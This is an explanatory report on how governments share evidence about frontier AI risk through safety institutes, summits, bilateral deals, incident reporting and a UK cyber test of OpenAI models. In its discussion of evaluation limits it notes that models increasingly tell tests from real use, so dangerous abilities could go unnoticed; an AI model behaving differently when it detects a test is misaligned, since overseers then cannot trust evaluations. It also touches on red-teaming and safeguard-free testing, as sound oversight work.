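# How governments share knowledge about AI risk: summits, joint testing and evidence exchange

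## What evidence about AI risk do governments hold, and who shares it with whom?

Governments share what they have learned about the dangers of the most capable AI systems and how to test for them. They began doing this in an organised way in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. They now also share knowledge through later summits, joint scientific reports, a network of state testing bodies, bilateral agreements and incident reports. Sharing is needed because a few companies produce most of the evidence and a few governments see part of it early, while other governments depend on what those companies and governments publish or pass on.

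### Advanced models and how testers examine them

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose AI models, the systems at issue here, as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, instead of one specialised function. An *advanced AI model*, or frontier model, is one of the most capable of its time, so the models that qualify change as newer ones overtake them. Developers train a model by running a very large body of data through a network of simple connected units while an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, until the output improves. Because developers do not program the model's abilities directly and cannot read them from the finished weights, they mostly have to learn what it can do by trying it. The report counts the difficulty of interpreting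 weights, along with the unpredictable arrival of new capabilities, among the main technical obstacles to managing risk.

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The tester starts from a question (could this model help someone break into a company's network?), turns it into tasks with a scoring rule, runs the model on them repeatedly, and compares the scores with those of earlier models or of people. In *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, Kore and Dhawan sort the work of state testers into four types. Automated assessments run the model through a set of tasks. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to get harmful output from the model. Uplift evaluations measure how much more a person can do with the model than without it, and agent evaluations examine what a model does when it can act with some autonomy.

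How much a test can reveal depends on its timing and the tester's access. A *pre-deployment evaluation* happens before the developer releases the model, while there is still time to add safeguards. A tester with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine the model's internals. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, argues that the remote access that companies voluntarily offer may be too limited for a thorough evaluation.

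Even a good evaluation does not certify a model as safe, and according to Kore and Dhawan the British institute does not use its tests that way. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. Kore and Dhawan also discuss work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably. A test result describes one version of one model under one set of conditions, so a government that receives another government's score without the method has little to act on.

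### Why the evidence sits in so few places

Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so few organisations do it. These developers have access to a model before anyone else, run the first tests on it and can watch how customers use it. Much of what the public knows about serious AI risks came from these firms. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes largely from companies' security analyses. But developers have commercial reasons to keep such information to themselves.

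Governments obtain evidence about AI risk by law, by voluntary agreement, or through their leverage over companies based in their territory. The European Union has gone furthest by law. Its AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, can demand information from developers and impose sanctions. Britain relies on voluntary agreement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the country's AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but stress that it cannot compel any company to provide a model. The United States also relies on voluntary agreements, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before and after release. But the United States also has leverage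 that Britain lacks, because most of the leading developers are based there.

In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Politico reporting cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official explained the policy by saying "Because they're American companies"; the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the British testers. The administration dropped the request less than three weeks later, according to a Telegraph story summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Stan, citing Bloomberg, calls the British institute the best-funded state AI body in the world, but during those weeks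 its early access to American models depended on the US government.

Any institute with enough computing power and staff can test open-weight models without asking the company or its government, because the developers publish the weights. This doesn't give institutes access to the strongest closed models.

### What a national AI institute does

A national AI institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI and researches its risks. *AI Safety Institutes* lists three functions for these bodies: evaluating AI systems, conducting or funding basic safety research, and sharing information among governments, companies, academics and the public. Most have no regulatory power. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which both does technical work and enforces the law.

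The AI Security Institute is a directorate of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it and narrowed its focus to threats such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute's staff say they are offering expertise for voluntary practice and do not seek to impose requirements on developers.

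The US AI Safety Institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and now appears on the website of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The latest name is consistent with an executive order of 29 September 2026 that, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". In recent American documents, "SI" therefore means what other governments call AI, not the hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities that developers usually mean by "superintelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI".

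The Canadian AI Safety Institute is a different organisation that shares the old initials CAISI. It belongs to the federal industry department and draws on the National Research Council and on CIFAR, a research organisation that funds outside experts on the institute's behalf. In documents from 2025 or most of 2026, "CAISI" may mean either body.

The Canadian institute and the US centre have different mandates. The Canadian institute's stated goal is to advance the science of AI safety with international partners, so that governments can understand and act on the risks. NIST gives the US centre a similar testing role, with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as priorities, but also asks it to assess "adversary" systems, including by searching for hidden backdoors. The centre must also oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and help secure US dominance of international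 standards, so partners that receive its testing methods are dealing with a scientific body that also advocates for US interests.

Japan and Singapore also set up AI safety institutes early. Both belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the "Network"), which has ten members (AI Security Institute, 2026). The others are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United States. The Network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Some members have far less capacity to run tests than others, and few governments can match what AI companies pay engineers.

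### Five kinds of knowledge that can cross a border

Findings about models are the most obvious thing to share. Britain's AI Security Institute published a comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking tasks. Two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months. This helps countries that can test only open models, because it suggests how far their own results lag behind the frontier, at least on cyber. The US centre has assessed GLM-5.2 too. The second set of tests could be a valuable check or duplicated work, depending on how far the two institutes measured the same thing, which is one reason to share more than headline results.

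Governments can share testing methods more easily than findings, because a method need not reveal any company's secrets. On 24 November 2026 the US centre released a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much a model adds to a person's abilities. NIST is taking public comments until 22 February 2027, so foreign institutes can criticise the draft as well as use it. Publishing a method also lets outsiders judge the findings based on it. In July 2026 the Canadian AI Safety Institute published a post on what evaluators should disclose about their tests so that readers can understand and trust the results.

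Releasing a method as software lets other teams run it. The British institute released an open-source library for assessing models' capabilities, and according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted its tools. Shared code saves other teams the work of writing their own. It also removes one source of disagreement, since two teams that run the same tasks with the same scoring can rule those out as the cause of any difference in their results.

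Incident reports concern events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to it. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May 2026 workshop, defines information sharing as a continuous exchange in several directions among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying event has occurred. For example, President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times. Such a duty informs the government that receives the reports, but other countries learn of an incident only if that government, the company or the press tells them.

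Lessons on building an institute are the least technical of the five, and perhaps the most urgent for a newcomer. They cover whom to hire, how to compete with private salaries and what to ask of companies. Britain has supplied many of them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that ten other countries have set up similar organisations, often with British help. But they take the number from the May 2024 announcement of the Network, and *AI Safety Institutes* listed France, Italy, Germany and Australia as still without a dedicated body at that time. The figure therefore better reflects how many governments had signed up than how many institutes were operating.

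### The channels

Governments share these kinds of knowledge through five main channels, and evidence that is shared more widely tends to be more processed. The *International AI Safety Report* has the broadest reach. Its advisory panel includes nominees from China, India, Nigeria and Rwanda, which are not members of the Network, but the report reviews research that is already available, and the February 2026 edition covers only work published before December 2025. Two governments that trust each other can exchange newer and more sensitive material. The agreement that Britain and Canada renewed on 13 October 2026 covers information on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, evaluation practice and technical standards. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) also includes a commitment to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

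| Channel | Who takes part | What passes through it | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits | Governments, with developers and researchers as guests | Declarations, voluntary commitments, mandates for joint work | Final statements are; private talks are not |
| Scientific assessments | Independent experts, with advisers whom governments and international organisations nominate | Reviews of existing research, without policy recommendations | Yes |
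| The Network | Institutes or other public bodies from nine countries and the EU | Testing methods, results of joint tests, agreed practice | In part: members publish selected papers |
| Bilateral agreements | Two governments or their institutes | Findings, methods, staff, coordinated tests | The terms often are; the findings need not be |
| Incident reporting | Developers and a designated authority, sometimes other governments | Formal notices of harmful or dangerous events | Depends on each system's rules |

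## What do governments gain by sharing evidence, and what do they hold back?

Much of the argument for sharing comes from policy researchers writing in 2024, around the time the Network first met in San Francisco that November. The institutes had barely begun to work together, and the researchers predicted that sharing would reduce duplicated work, add capacity, bring the institutes' methods closer together and build trust between governments.

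### Four expected gains

Adan, Guest and Araujo argue in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* that if AI safety institutes (AISIs) shared test results, they would repeat fewer tests, and those without access to a model would still learn what it can do. To avoid overlap before any tests are run, Thurnherr (2025) suggests in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that institutes exchange research agendas and open questions, so that each can choose problems its partners aren't working on.

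*Safer together*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes bolder ways to save work. Institutes could specialise, with one concentrating on incident response, for example, and another on technical tests. They could also recognise each other's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to put the same model through similar tests in several countries. Either way, a government would rely on tests it did not run, which the essay warns could be harmful if a political shift ended the cooperation. In September 2026, a partner that had left cyber testing to Britain could have gone without early British results on new American models while the White House's request stood.

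Addressing the American and British institutes, Thurnherr argues that they would gain capacity by sharing, even though they would give more than they receive. Both have limited staff, and partners with early access to their methods, preliminary findings and software could take on research that the two would otherwise do alone. This assumes that the partners have people and computing power to spare.

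Agreement on methods would help developers as well as governments. Thurnherr argues that a company facing similar tests everywhere can put its effort into safeguards instead of reconciling conflicting demands. It also has less to gain by moving to the country with the weakest standards. According to *Position: AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols* (2026), without common technical standards, one country may class a system as low risk and another as high risk, and companies face duplicated assessments. But two governments can use the same test and still disagree about what to do with the score. Thurnherr treats risk thresholds as a political choice for each country, and Adan and colleagues would leave the question of acceptable risk outside the Network's work.

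Trust is the hardest of these gains to measure. Thurnherr argues that other countries may hold the governments that host leading developers more responsible for preventing global harm, and that by being open, these governments signal that they take the responsibility seriously. Building trust this way is somewhat circular, because governments share sensitive evidence with partners they already trust, but they can start with material that would do little damage if it leaked.

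### Which AI matters need international handling

Some AI problems need little international machinery. Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, compare nine policy areas using four factors that give states a reason to act together:

- *Cross-border externalities* are effects that AI developed in one country has on people in another.
- *Regulatory arbitrage* occurs when companies move to places with looser rules.
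- *Uneven governance capacity* means that some governments lack the means to do what others can.
- *Interoperability* is the degree to which national rules and standards work together. As Bengio and colleagues explain, incompatible standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

Dennis and colleagues find strong benefits in handling five areas internationally: model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management protocols, oversight of companies that rent out computing power, and content provenance (tracing where content came from). All four factors plausibly apply to evaluations. People in many countries use a model built in California, few of their governments can test it, nobody can compare scores from incompatible tests, and a developer could favour a country that tests lightly.

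The benefits are lower or mixed for data privacy, training data provenance, chip distribution and bias mitigation. *What should be internationalised in AI Governance?*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, which collaborated on the study, concludes that governments should handle these four areas nationally or with less international involvement.

Bengio and colleagues list the drawbacks of coordination as constraints on sovereignty, less room for countries to experiment with different rules, and slow negotiations between governments with different priorities. Exchanging evidence avoids much of this, because a government that receives a test result remains free to decide what to do about it. Governments that agreed to mutual recognition of evaluations would give up some of that freedom. A strong case for handling evaluations internationally does not settle how much of each evaluation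 a government should disclose, or how much work the exchange would save.

### A worked example of the savings

Suppose, for illustration, that ten institutes each want 20 test suites (sets of tasks with scoring rules) and that each suite takes 1 unit of effort to build. If each institute builds all its own suites, they use 10 × 20 × 1 = 200 units in total.

Now suppose that they divide the work. One institute builds each suite for 1 unit, and another reruns it once as a check for 0.3. The nine institutes that did not build the suite then adapt it to their own languages, computers and purposes for 0.2 each. Coordination costs each institute 2 units. The total is

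20 × (1 + 0.3 + 9 × 0.2) + 10 × 2 = 62 + 20 = 82 units.

The institutes save 118 units, or 59%. If they split the work evenly, each spends 8.2 units on a set of suites that would have taken it 20 units alone.

Adaptation accounts for 36 of the 82 units, so the result depends heavily on how easily one institute can adapt another's suite. The saving disappears if adapting a suite takes about 0.86 units, nearly as much as building one. Poor documentation could therefore eliminate much of the gain even when the institutes share everything.

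The example also assumes that all ten institutes would otherwise have built all 20 suites. If only three had the resources to do so, separate work would have taken 60 units, compared with 82 for the shared programme. Sharing would then have taken 22 more units, but seven more institutes would have had working tests. Because the Network's members differ so much in capacity, some of the benefit of sharing is likely to be tests that members with fewer resources would not have built themselves, which a count of avoided duplicates would miss.

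### When duplication catches errors

Some duplication is useful. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes share so much that they all depend on the same methods, and argues that in a field this young, several institutes should each scrutinise some of the same results and methods. A simple probability calculation shows how much less effective that scrutiny can be when institutes share their tools.

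Suppose a test has probability *p* = 0.1 of giving the wrong verdict on a model. If two institutes write and run their tests independently, both are wrong with probability *p*² = 0.01. Now suppose they share some code, and half of each test's errors come from it. An error in the shared code makes both institutes wrong, with probability 0.05. The chance that both make separate errors adds only about 0.0025. Both are therefore wrong about 5% of the time, roughly five times as often as with independent tests.

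More reruns don't help much, because every run contains the shared error. Ten institutes running the same code would still all be wrong about 5% of the time. Agreement also becomes misleading. If each verdict is yes or no, two independent institutes disagree 18% of the time, and each disagreement prompts someone to look for the mistake. With the shared code they disagree about 9% of the time, so their results look more consistent even though they are more often wrong together.

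The calculation holds *p* fixed, but sharing can also reduce errors, since more people read the code and one correction can reach every user. If half of the remaining errors still came from the shared part, though, the error rate would have to fall from 0.1 to about 0.02 before two institutes with common code did as well as two independent ones. That is a lot to expect of code review, especially when the mistake is in the choice of tasks and the program runs as intended.

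Institutes can still share tools, as long as they don't count a rerun as an independent test. Rerunning the same suite will catch a wrong setting or an unlucky sample, but it is less likely to catch a mistaken scoring rule, which is the kind of error participants encountered in the Network's 2024 pilot exercise. To catch that kind of error, a second team needs to write its own tasks and scoring from a description of what the test should measure. It can safely use the same software to send tasks to a model and record the answers. But if both teams use the same AI model to grade answers, their results will share that model's grading mistakes.

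Independent checks need not require many extra resources. In the worked example, replacing every 0.3-unit rerun with a second suite built from scratch raises the total from 82 units to 96, still less than half of the 200 needed if ten institutes each build everything. Replacing reruns for only the five suites that matter most to decisions raises the total to 85.5. The monoculture objection is therefore a good reason to keep a second version of important tests, but a weak reason for every institute to build its own full set.

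### What can go wrong when evidence travels

An institute that shares evidence too freely may lose the cooperation of the companies it tests. Thurnherr notes that a developer under no legal duty can stop handing over information, and that the institute may not know enough to ask for what it is missing. Adan and colleagues add that companies may hesitate to sign voluntary testing agreements if they expect the results to circulate widely. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the British institute for the second time in a month. The reported reason for that dispute was a request from the White House, so it is not evidence that sharing made the companies less willing to cooperate.

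In *Position*, a paper on privacy in outside evaluations, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) write that a privacy problem exists when an evaluator needs information that a model's owner wants to keep private. For example, the evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards to measure its full abilities, while the owner wants to restrict that version because it will comply with harmful requests. The owner may also want to see information that the evaluator keeps secret, such as its test questions. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. Passing the evidence to other governments adds parties with their own needs, which the developer may never have agreed to meet.

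Each additional recipient is also another possible source of a leak. If, hypothetically, ten recipients each had an independent 2% chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18%. Stolen model weights could help a rival state catch up with the leading developers, or give criminals a powerful model. Thurnherr argues that even test results can do harm, by pointing a competitor towards research it would not otherwise have thought promising.

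Evaluation methods are also difficult to share. Evaluators have to draw out a model's dangerous abilities to measure them, and the techniques that do this well can help someone misuse the same model. An institute also cannot simply share "safety" research and withhold "capability" research because, as Thurnherr observes, work that makes a system safer often makes it more reliable, and therefore more useful to whoever has it.

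Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about these security risks in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They argue that deeper access helps outside testers find dangers they would otherwise miss, and that testers often get too little of it. Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the British institute each had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards that other industries already use, including encrypted transfers, logs of who opened which file, accounts that expire automatically and supervised reading rooms. These would make a leak less likely and easier to trace. But the proposals concern a company and an evaluator that can sign a contract. A company would find it much harder to enforce a confidentiality agreement against a foreign government that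 had received the evidence second-hand.

Test questions can lose their value even if no dangerous content leaks. Developers train models on text from much of the internet, so a published test may end up in the training data of later models. Those models may then score well because they were trained on the answers, a problem called contamination. Bucknall and colleagues point out that questions can also be exposed when a tester sends them to a model on the developer's own servers, because the developer could record them. They say this risk is why testers ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, and held back the fully private part. If ten institutes run the same confidential questions through many companies' servers, they expose those questions far more often than one institute would.

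### How Thurnherr decides what to share

Thurnherr turns the main benefits and risks into a procedure for the American and British institutes. An official first asks whether sharing a piece of information with the Network could build trust or capacity, foster consensus or do some other good. If so, the official asks whether the information includes anything sensitive or proprietary, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or increase national security risks.

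If the answer to both is no, the institute shares the information. A clear yes is a reason to withhold it from the Network for now, though the institute might still give it to a trusted ally. Officials decide unclear cases one at a time, according to their own country's priorities. Thurnherr sorts common types of information into three tiers on this basis.

The first tier, "No Brainers", covers information to share by default. It includes lessons on building an institute, standards for evaluations and risk management, definitions of an AI incident, and software for running tests. Thurnherr's example of such software is Inspect, the British institute's open-source library. Information in this tier reveals little about any company's model and may help partners start work sooner.

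The "Gray Area" covers information that could be valuable to partners but might also help a competitor or an attacker. It includes preliminary research, forecasts of future models' abilities, detailed evaluation methods and results from tests of released models. The level of detail matters because a general account of a model's abilities may raise no objections, while the complete record of a test could reveal how to bring out a dangerous ability.

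Thurnherr's "High Trust" tier covers information that the institutes should not share with the whole Network by default. It includes model weights, other trade secrets, access to unreleased models and detailed reports of cyber incidents at leading AI companies. Those reports could reveal weaknesses that help thieves steal a model. Test results also belong in this tier until the model is released, when they move to the Gray Area.

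The rule on timing protects developers from competitors, but it puts other governments at a serious disadvantage. Results are most useful before release, when the developer can still add safeguards and governments can warn the operators of vulnerable systems. Under Thurnherr's scheme, most of the Network would normally have to wait until customers had the model.

Thurnherr acknowledges that the framework is provisional and its categories are broad. The framework also depends on circumstances that can change. For instance, institutes would have less reason to worry about losing companies' goodwill if they gained the power to compel disclosure. More seriously, the procedure leaves out the danger of monoculture, which Thurnherr mentions only as a subject for later research. It therefore puts testing software in the tier to share by default because a leak would do little harm, although the error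 calculation shows that wide use of the same software has a drawback even when nothing leaks.

### Canada's advice on selective disclosure

Canada's July 2026 guidance begins with the people who will read an evaluation. The Canadian institute's parent department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), published it as part of a series by Network members. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends as much openness as possible, in proportion to the risks of the system under test. At a minimum, evaluators should state:

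- what the test is for, and which uses of the model it covers;
- what they measured, and how;
- the exact version of the model and its settings;
- the uncertainty and limits of the results; and
- any conflict of interest, such as a financial tie to the developer.

The advice on uncertainty matters a great deal when institutes compare results. In ISED's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range of scores the evaluator would expect from other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scores 87% may be no better. Similarly, results of 83% and 87% from two institutes do not necessarily conflict, but the institutes can only tell if both publish their intervals.

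*Selective disclosure* means publishing an evaluation's purpose, method and limits while withholding details that could enable misuse or spoil the test. ISED distinguishes three audiences. The public should get enough information to understand the result, but not instructions for misuse. Trusted bodies, such as governments and designated evaluation networks, may receive more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to fix it.

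If evaluators withhold a dataset because it contains dangerous questions about weapons or cyberattacks, ISED advises them to still explain how they created and checked it, describe its contents in general terms and perhaps provide harmless artificial examples. If the concern is contamination, where models train on the questions and make the test useless, evaluators can keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the public and private parts. A much higher score on the public part suggests that the model has seen those questions before. ISED adds that keeping only a small part private does not reduce the risk substantially, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training.

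An evaluator may want to give a developer a full account of a weakness in its model while withholding most of the test questions. The developer needs to know about the weakness, but it could also train its next model on the questions.

ISED and Thurnherr also differ on how far to trust the Network. ISED names the Network's members among the bodies that could securely receive methods for getting round a model's safeguards. Thurnherr would decide case by case whether to share detailed methods for bringing out dangerous abilities. Adan and colleagues suggest restricting methods for national security tests to institutes that have the necessary security and whose governments already share intelligence. This caution seems justified for the most dangerous material, since membership of the Network does not show that an institute can keep secrets. ISED's guidance is compatible with such limits, because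 it calls for suitable controls and does not require anyone to send everything to all ten members.

### One cyber test, sorted into tiers

A British result from December 2026 illustrates these distinctions. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to find out whether a model could independently discover and exploit a way into a well-designed network whose designers had not deliberately left one open. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

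AISI also published important limits of its tests. It ran them with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra starting access. A foreign government that saw only the success rate could easily draw the wrong conclusion. Rerunning the tests might not have revealed the setup error, because a partner using a copy of the same network could have reproduced it along with the result.

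AISI did not sort its work into Thurnherr's tiers, but her questions suggest roughly the following arrangement.

| Part of the work | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, general design, models tested and known limits | No Brainers | Helps others interpret the result without showing them how to repeat an attack |
| Overall success rates after the models' release | Gray Area | Warns defenders, but may affect relations with the developer |
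| Full records of the runs, and techniques for getting the models' best performance | Gray Area or High Trust, depending on detail | Lets partners check the work, but could help attackers |
| The simulated network itself | Gray Area | Lets partners repeat the test, but publication could spoil it for later models |
| Any weakness that also exists in real systems | High Trust | Attackers could exploit it before the owners fix it |
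| Access to the models without their safeguards | High Trust | Creates a risk of misuse and involves the developer's property |

Some of these placements are debatable. The simulated network resembles the testing software that Thurnherr would share by default, but it also contains the test itself, so it belongs in the Gray Area here. Officials might settle an unclear case as AISI did with the success rates, which it chose to publish when other organisations needed the warning. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience immediately. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reported the result, and AISI's admission that the speed of progress had surprised it, to readers in Pakistan, which is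 not a member of the Network.

The published material is enough to warn another government, but not to let it check the result. To do that, its experts would need the detailed records or the simulated network, and probably access to the models without their safeguards. They could get some of this through a bilateral agreement, or by visiting the British institute and working on its machines. Charnock and colleagues discuss two technologies that could in principle let a partner check a test without receiving the model or seeing the questions. Secure enclaves are sealed areas of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the computer's owner. Zero-knowledge proofs let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. Charnock and colleagues think these tools probably need to become more efficient before evaluators can rely on them for large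 computations.

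## What have the international AI summits done for the exchange of evidence?

Britain could test OpenAI's models on Zero Energy because it had a state institute to run the tests and companies willing to hand over their models. It announced both at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Three more summits have followed, in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and the next is in Geneva in June 2027. Nothing governments have signed at them is legally binding, so a summit helps the exchange of evidence only if it leads someone to build, publish or test something.

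### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society attended the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The EU and the 28 countries represented, including the United States and China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, and New Zealand joined them a year later. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks, develop tools for safety testing and support an international network of research on frontier AI. They assigned none of this work to anyone and set no timetable beyond a plan to meet again in 2024.

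The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) contains more specific promises. The countries attending backed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead the writing, with advisers from the participating countries. This became the *International AI Safety Report*, the most direct example of a summit promise leading to a lasting source of shared evidence. An interim edition came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026, each shortly before a summit.

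Some of the governments and companies also agreed that states should test the next generation of models before release. The governments would develop their own testing "depending on their circumstances", and the companies would support independent evaluation of their next models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute to do this work, and the United States announced its own institute at the same summit.

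The testing promise has only partly worked. The British institute gained early access to many models, but the arrangement remained voluntary, so Anthropic broke no rule when it withheld Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. Several people at Bletchley had foreseen this weakness and suggested that governments would eventually need to make the commitments law.

That was one of eight more ambitious ideas that the participants left for later summits. Another was that governments might treat some models as dangerous until proven safe. Participants also discussed testing models early in training, setting measurable limits on how often a system may fail, and requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure. Several of these ideas reappeared in autumn 2026, but in statements that leaders drew up outside the summit series.

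### Seoul, May 2024

The leaders' meeting in Seoul was much smaller. Ten countries and the EU, but not China, signed the Seoul Declaration and an accompanying Statement of Intent on cooperation in AI safety science. The statement was the Network's founding document, but it was vague. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found no specific goals or mechanisms in it (*The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024). The signatories wrote only that cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing information and developing evaluations together.

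Even so, the promise led to an organisation within six months. Technical experts from nine countries and the EU held the Network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not become members, while Kenya joined without having signed it. The members still had to decide what the Network was for. CSIS urged them to agree on priorities, deliverables and timelines, and warned that cooperation would take up the time of a small group of officials who already had to serve the G7, the United Nations, the OECD and several other bodies.

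Sixteen developers made a more precise promise in Seoul by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and when it would refuse to develop or release a model. The deadline was the Paris summit, nine months later. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before it, while some others missed it. Anthropic and OpenAI already had such frameworks before Seoul, so the idea didn't originate with the commitments. But the commitments probably affected when some of the slower companies published, and they made it easy for outsiders to see which companies hadn't.

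### Paris, February 2025

France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and broadened its subject to include jobs, energy and public-interest uses of AI. About sixty countries, including China and India, signed the final statement, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security.

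The signatories of the Paris statement promised to share knowledge, but mainly about AI's effects on work, through a network of observatories, and about its energy use. The statement did little to help them exchange evidence about dangerous capabilities. Some policymakers see Paris as the point where the summits' priorities began to shift from governance to commerce, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026).

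The summit may still have helped by hastening the creation of a dedicated French institute. France had joined the Network without one, and CSIS had suggested in 2024 that it might announce one at the Paris meeting. France announced the institute on 31 January 2025, less than two weeks before the meeting.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India held the largest of the summits and the first in the Global South. When India published the New Delhi Declaration, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia (The Week, *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration*, 2026). The total later rose to 91 (Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*).

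CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes the declaration as a set of voluntary principles under seven headings. One covers secure and trusted AI, and others cover economic growth, science, skills and access to AI resources. Nolan found that the declaration gave little operational detail, and noted that it called for fair access to AI without addressing how few countries and companies have the computing power and expertise to build advanced models.

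In the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, Indian and global developers agreed to publish anonymised, aggregated information on how people use their systems. Governments could use this information to study effects on jobs and productivity that they cannot observe themselves. The companies also agreed to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultural settings, where a model that performs well in English may be less reliable.

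It will be hard to tell whether the first of these commitments changes anything. Before the summit, Anthropic and OpenAI had both already published studies of how customers used their models, so another study from either would not show that the commitment had worked. A report from a company that had never published one would be better evidence.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments at all, and hoped these would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that people had urgently discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors, but the official outcome covered none of them. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, used his speech to reject centralised oversight of AI. The United States still endorsed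 the declaration, which suggests that endorsing it required little.

### A sixteen-month wait for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss government wants it to address the participation of developing countries and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical use. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti, a former director-general of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge and plans to spend nearly 6 million francs, as ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported.

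The summits are getting further apart. Seoul came less than seven months after Bletchley, Paris nine months after Seoul, and New Delhi a year after Paris. Geneva will follow sixteen months after New Delhi, and in the autumn of 2026 some leaders acted without waiting for it. If summits are useful mainly because they give people a deadline, longer gaps make them less useful, particularly when the British institute's hardest cyber test can go from unsolved to solved within months.

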